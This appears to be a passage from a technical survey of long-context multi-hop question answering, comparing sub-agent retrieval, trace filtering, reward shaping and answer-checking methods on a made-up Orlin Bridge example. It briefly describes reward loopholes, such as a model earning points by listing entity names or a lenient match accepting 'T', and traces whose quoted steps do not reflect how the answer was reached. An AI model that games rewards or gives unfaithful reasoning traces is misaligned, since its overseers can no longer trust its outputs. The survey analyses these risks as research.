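Sub-agents did far better than either search method, but worse than giving the model all the documents. They cost less than using the full text, at $0.10 per question instead of $0.27, but took longer, at 55 seconds instead of 46. Most of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the sub-agents, since the system used only 19% fewer tokens. The cheaper model may also explain some of the lost accuracy, but the study did not test its effect separately from that of using sub-agents.

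The largest gap between sub-agents and the full text was on chains of reasoning, although that row has only 11 questions. Chains are difficult for this design because the sub-agents work at the same time and have no access to each other's findings. In the Orlin example, the sub-agent with passage B cannot identify Marta Voss as relevant, and the coordinator has never received her name. The coordinator would have to request the birthplace of every person mentioned in any document and leave the linking to the last stage. A second round of searches, based on the first reports, would let the coordinator request information about Voss directly, but SPD-RAG has only one round.

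SPD-RAG makes more sense for collections too large to fit in a single prompt. Akay and colleagues designed a way to merge reports in several rounds for such collections, but they never needed it in their tests.

### Training on selected traces

These prompts and systems leave the model unchanged. Zhu and colleagues, whose comparison of prompts found no consistent benefit from written steps in small models, trained models to write better ones:

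1. The model writes 30 traces for each of 3,000 MuSiQue questions, with 10,000 to 16,000 tokens of text per question. The prompt tells it to quote the passages that it relies on.
2. A program keeps only the traces whose final answer matches the reference.
3. The program rejects any trace with a quotation that does not match the source exactly.
4. GPT-4o-mini rates the remaining traces from 1 to 100. It considers whether the steps are coherent, rely on the quoted text and avoid irrelevant detail. It sees the question and the trace, but not the source text.
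5. The model trains on the highest-rated trace for each question.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with training on the same questions with answers alone. The F1 score on MuSiQue was 13.6 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.5 for Qwen2.5 32B. For the two smaller models, they also measured the effect of adding each filter:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
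| Answers only | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Traces with the right answer | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| Traces with the right answer and exact quotations | 54.8 | 50.9 |
| The highest-rated of those traces | 60.6 | 53.0 |

Exact quotations added only about a point. One possible reason is that the answer filter had already removed most traces with false statements, because a mistake in an early hop usually makes the answer wrong. Choosing the highest-rated trace added 5.8 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen.

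However, accuracy peaked at 30 sampled traces per question for Qwen and 50 for Llama, then fell as more were sampled. Zhu and colleagues suspect that quality is harder to judge consistently in a larger pool. With more traces to choose from, the top-rated one is more likely to be one that the judge overrated.

The trained models scored 8 to 10 points higher than those trained on answers alone, averaged over seven question sets. But the researchers started with base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The developers' own instruction-trained versions scored within about 2.5 points of the new models on average, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The new models did beat those versions by 7 to 15 points on MuSiQue, the dataset used to train them. The method's main drawback is having to sample the 90,000 traces.

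### Rewards for more than the answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers treats all correct replies as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" although it had cited the song "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance", and this reply would earn the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

Their method, LongTraceRL, gives 0.7 points for a right answer and up to 0.3 more for naming the entities on the correct chain, depending on how many the reply names relative to the best reply in the group. On the Orlin question, a right answer that mentions Marta Voss would earn 1.0, while "Telmark" alone would earn 0.7. A wrong answer earns nothing. When the researchers also rewarded wrong answers for naming the entities, their smallest model's average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, because it could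 earn points by listing names.

The reward checks only whether a name appears. A reply that says "Marta Voss designed the Orlin Tunnel and was born in Telmark" would also earn 1.0, even though its first step is false.

Lin and colleagues trained models on 2,815 eight-hop questions, each with about 128,000 tokens of text. As distractors, they used documents that the search agent had opened but not cited, and they filled the remaining space with search results it had not opened. Compared with training on the same data with a reward for answers alone, the extra reward raised the average score on five long-text tests by 5.3 points for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but by only 0.9 points for a model with 8 billion and 1.4 points for one with 30 billion.

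*Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other problem, that training penalizes sound steps in a wrong reply. Under DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scoring, when a quarter of the attempts are correct, every step in a wrong attempt scores about −0.58. If the model wrote "Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge" before going wrong, training would make that correct step less likely too.

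Peng and colleagues shrink the penalty for such steps:

new penalty = old penalty × (1 − v × s)

Here v is 1 if a judge model rates the step as valid and 0 if not, and s is the step's similarity to a reference trace. For a valid step with a similarity of 0.8, the penalty shrinks from −0.58 to −0.12, while an invalid step keeps the full −0.58. The researchers chose not to reward valid steps in wrong replies, because that could encourage plausible reasoning that never reaches the correct answer.

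On FRAMES, all six models tested scored 2 to 5 points higher with this method than with a reward for answers alone. On three multi-hop datasets, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 12. The non-thinking 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also improved on questions with seven or more hops, from 52.1% to 56.2%.

Even before training, wrong replies in this study named more of the correct entities than of the correct links between them, which suggests that the model often found the evidence but failed to combine it. During training, traces from the new method contained more of the correct links than traces from the answer-only reward, but according to the judge model they still covered less than 40% of the links. The method needs a reference chain for every question and a judge for the steps, so it suits artificial training questions better than real ones.

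### Harder questions and shorter texts

Another approach keeps the simple reward but changes the training material. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid the question inside a text of about 16,000 tokens. The model starts with a random 32-character code and looks for the entry that pairs it with another code. It follows the chain of codes until it reaches the question, which it then has to answer from the same text. Other chains lead to the wrong questions.

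Reinforcement learning with hidden questions raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on five datasets from 48.9 to 72.4. Training on ordinary multi-hop questions instead raised it to 66.2, about three quarters of the gain. The improvement carried over to texts longer than those used in training, with the score on 128,000-token RULER tests rising from 69.4 to 76.8. In the published examples, the trained model plans its steps, finds the evidence, reasons from it and then rechecks it.

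The reward has a loophole, because it accepts any reply that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. "Telmark or Sundby" would count as correct, and so would the letter "T". Even so, the trained model scored higher with this rule than with a strict exact match (72.4 compared with 69.2).

After finding that models answer SciTrek questions much better from short summaries than from full articles, Li and colleagues developed ProxyCoT, which trains a model in two stages. The model first learns through reinforcement learning to answer from only the needed evidence, usually a few hundred tokens. It is then trained to produce the same successful reasoning traces when given the full text.

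Both stages matter, but the second contributes most of the improvement on long texts. After the first stage alone, Qwen3-4B scored 91.5% on the summaries but only 29.0% on the full articles, slightly less than before any training. After both stages, it scored 46.5% on the full articles. Its traces also became shorter, averaging 617 tokens instead of 1,744, so the improvement did not come from writing more.

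The model still had difficulty finding evidence. On HotpotQA questions extended to about 78,000 tokens, it answered 52.7% correctly with the full text but 92.1% with only the needed sentences. The method also requires someone to mark those sentences beforehand. When a search program chose them instead, accuracy on the short version after the first stage was only 35.1%.

The table compares each method with ordinary reinforcement learning in the same study.

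| Method | Model and test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: reward for naming entities | Qwen3-4B with thinking, five long-text tests | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| Peng and colleagues: smaller penalties for valid steps | Qwen3-4B without thinking, FRAMES | 46.8 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| Wang and colleagues: hidden questions | Qwen2.5 7B, five datasets | 48.9 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
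| Li and colleagues: traces from short texts | Qwen3-4B without thinking, HotpotQA | 44.5 | 48.1 | 52.7 |
| Li and colleagues: traces from short texts | Qwen3-4B without thinking, SciTrek | 30.8 | 32.9 | 46.5 |

These figures do not show which method is best, because the studies used different tests and set-ups. Before any special training, a Qwen3-4B thinking model scored 60.8 on FRAMES in one study and 76.7 in another, a difference larger than most of the gains in the table.

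In one direct comparison, Lin and colleagues trained their three models on the LoongRL questions. The 4-billion-parameter model did not improve, the 8-billion one lost 2.6 points and the 30-billion one gained 2.8. All three were already reasoning models, whereas LoongRL's own tests started from ordinary models, which had more to learn.

### A full check of one answer

A user can also check a single answer without training anything. Suppose that a model answers the Orlin question with this trace:

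> Passage A says, "Marta Voss designed the Orlin Bridge." Passage B says, "Marta Voss was born in Telmark." So the answer is Telmark.

**Quotation matching** searches for each quotation in the passage that the trace cites. Both quotations appear there word for word. A program can run this check with very little compute, but it will also reject faithful paraphrases. Counting shared words, as Ye and Durrett's calibrator did, tolerates paraphrase, but a single wrong name barely changes the count.

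A reviewer can test each hop by writing down what the question requires before rereading the trace. Here, the question requires the designer of the Orlin Bridge and then that person's birthplace. The first quotation gives Marta Voss as the bridge's designer, and the second gives Telmark as the birthplace of someone with the same name, so both hops follow.

This step catches a model that quotes C and D accurately but answers "Sundby", because the first quotation is about the tunnel. It also catches a model that mistakes the bridge's restorer for its designer. A person or a second language model has to do this check, and either can be wrong.

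One check is to **delete a passage and ask again** in a new conversation without the old trace, because models often repeat a conclusion they have already written. The prompt should tell the model to say so if the passages do not contain the answer.

| Passage deleted | Expected reply | What a different reply suggests |
|---|---|---|
| B | The designer is Marta Voss, but her birthplace is missing | "Telmark" suggests memory or another source in the text. "Sundby" suggests that the model took the only birthplace left. |
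| A | The designer is missing | "Telmark" may come from memory, or from a guess that the bridge's designer is the person who did not design the tunnel. |
| D, as a control | Telmark | Any other answer suggests that the model is sensitive to changes that should not matter. |

With A deleted, a model that guesses between the two towns will answer "Telmark" half the time, so one run is weak evidence and the question is worth asking several times. Averaging the same kind of test over many questions gives the BNR. The test needs at least one extra model call per passage, so it is more practical for testing a system than for checking every answer.

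A wrong answer can pass the deletion test. If the model said "Sundby" because of C and D, deleting D would probably change its answer, which shows only that it relied on D. The three checks miss different errors:

| Error | Quotations | Hops | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace misquotes B as "Marta Voss was born in Sundby" | Caught | Missed | May be missed |
| The quotations are true but about Piet Kran | Missed | Caught | Missed |
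| The trace treats the bridge's restorer as its designer | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| B really says, "It is a myth that Marta Voss was born in Telmark" | Missed | Missed, unless the checker reads the whole sentence | Missed |
| The model remembered "Telmark" and added true steps | Missed | Missed | Usually caught |
| A and B are about two different women named Marta Voss | Missed | Missed | Missed |

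The four passages are not enough to settle the last case, because they connect the designer with the woman born in Telmark only by name. The user would need another source, such as a biography that mentions both the bridge and the birthplace.
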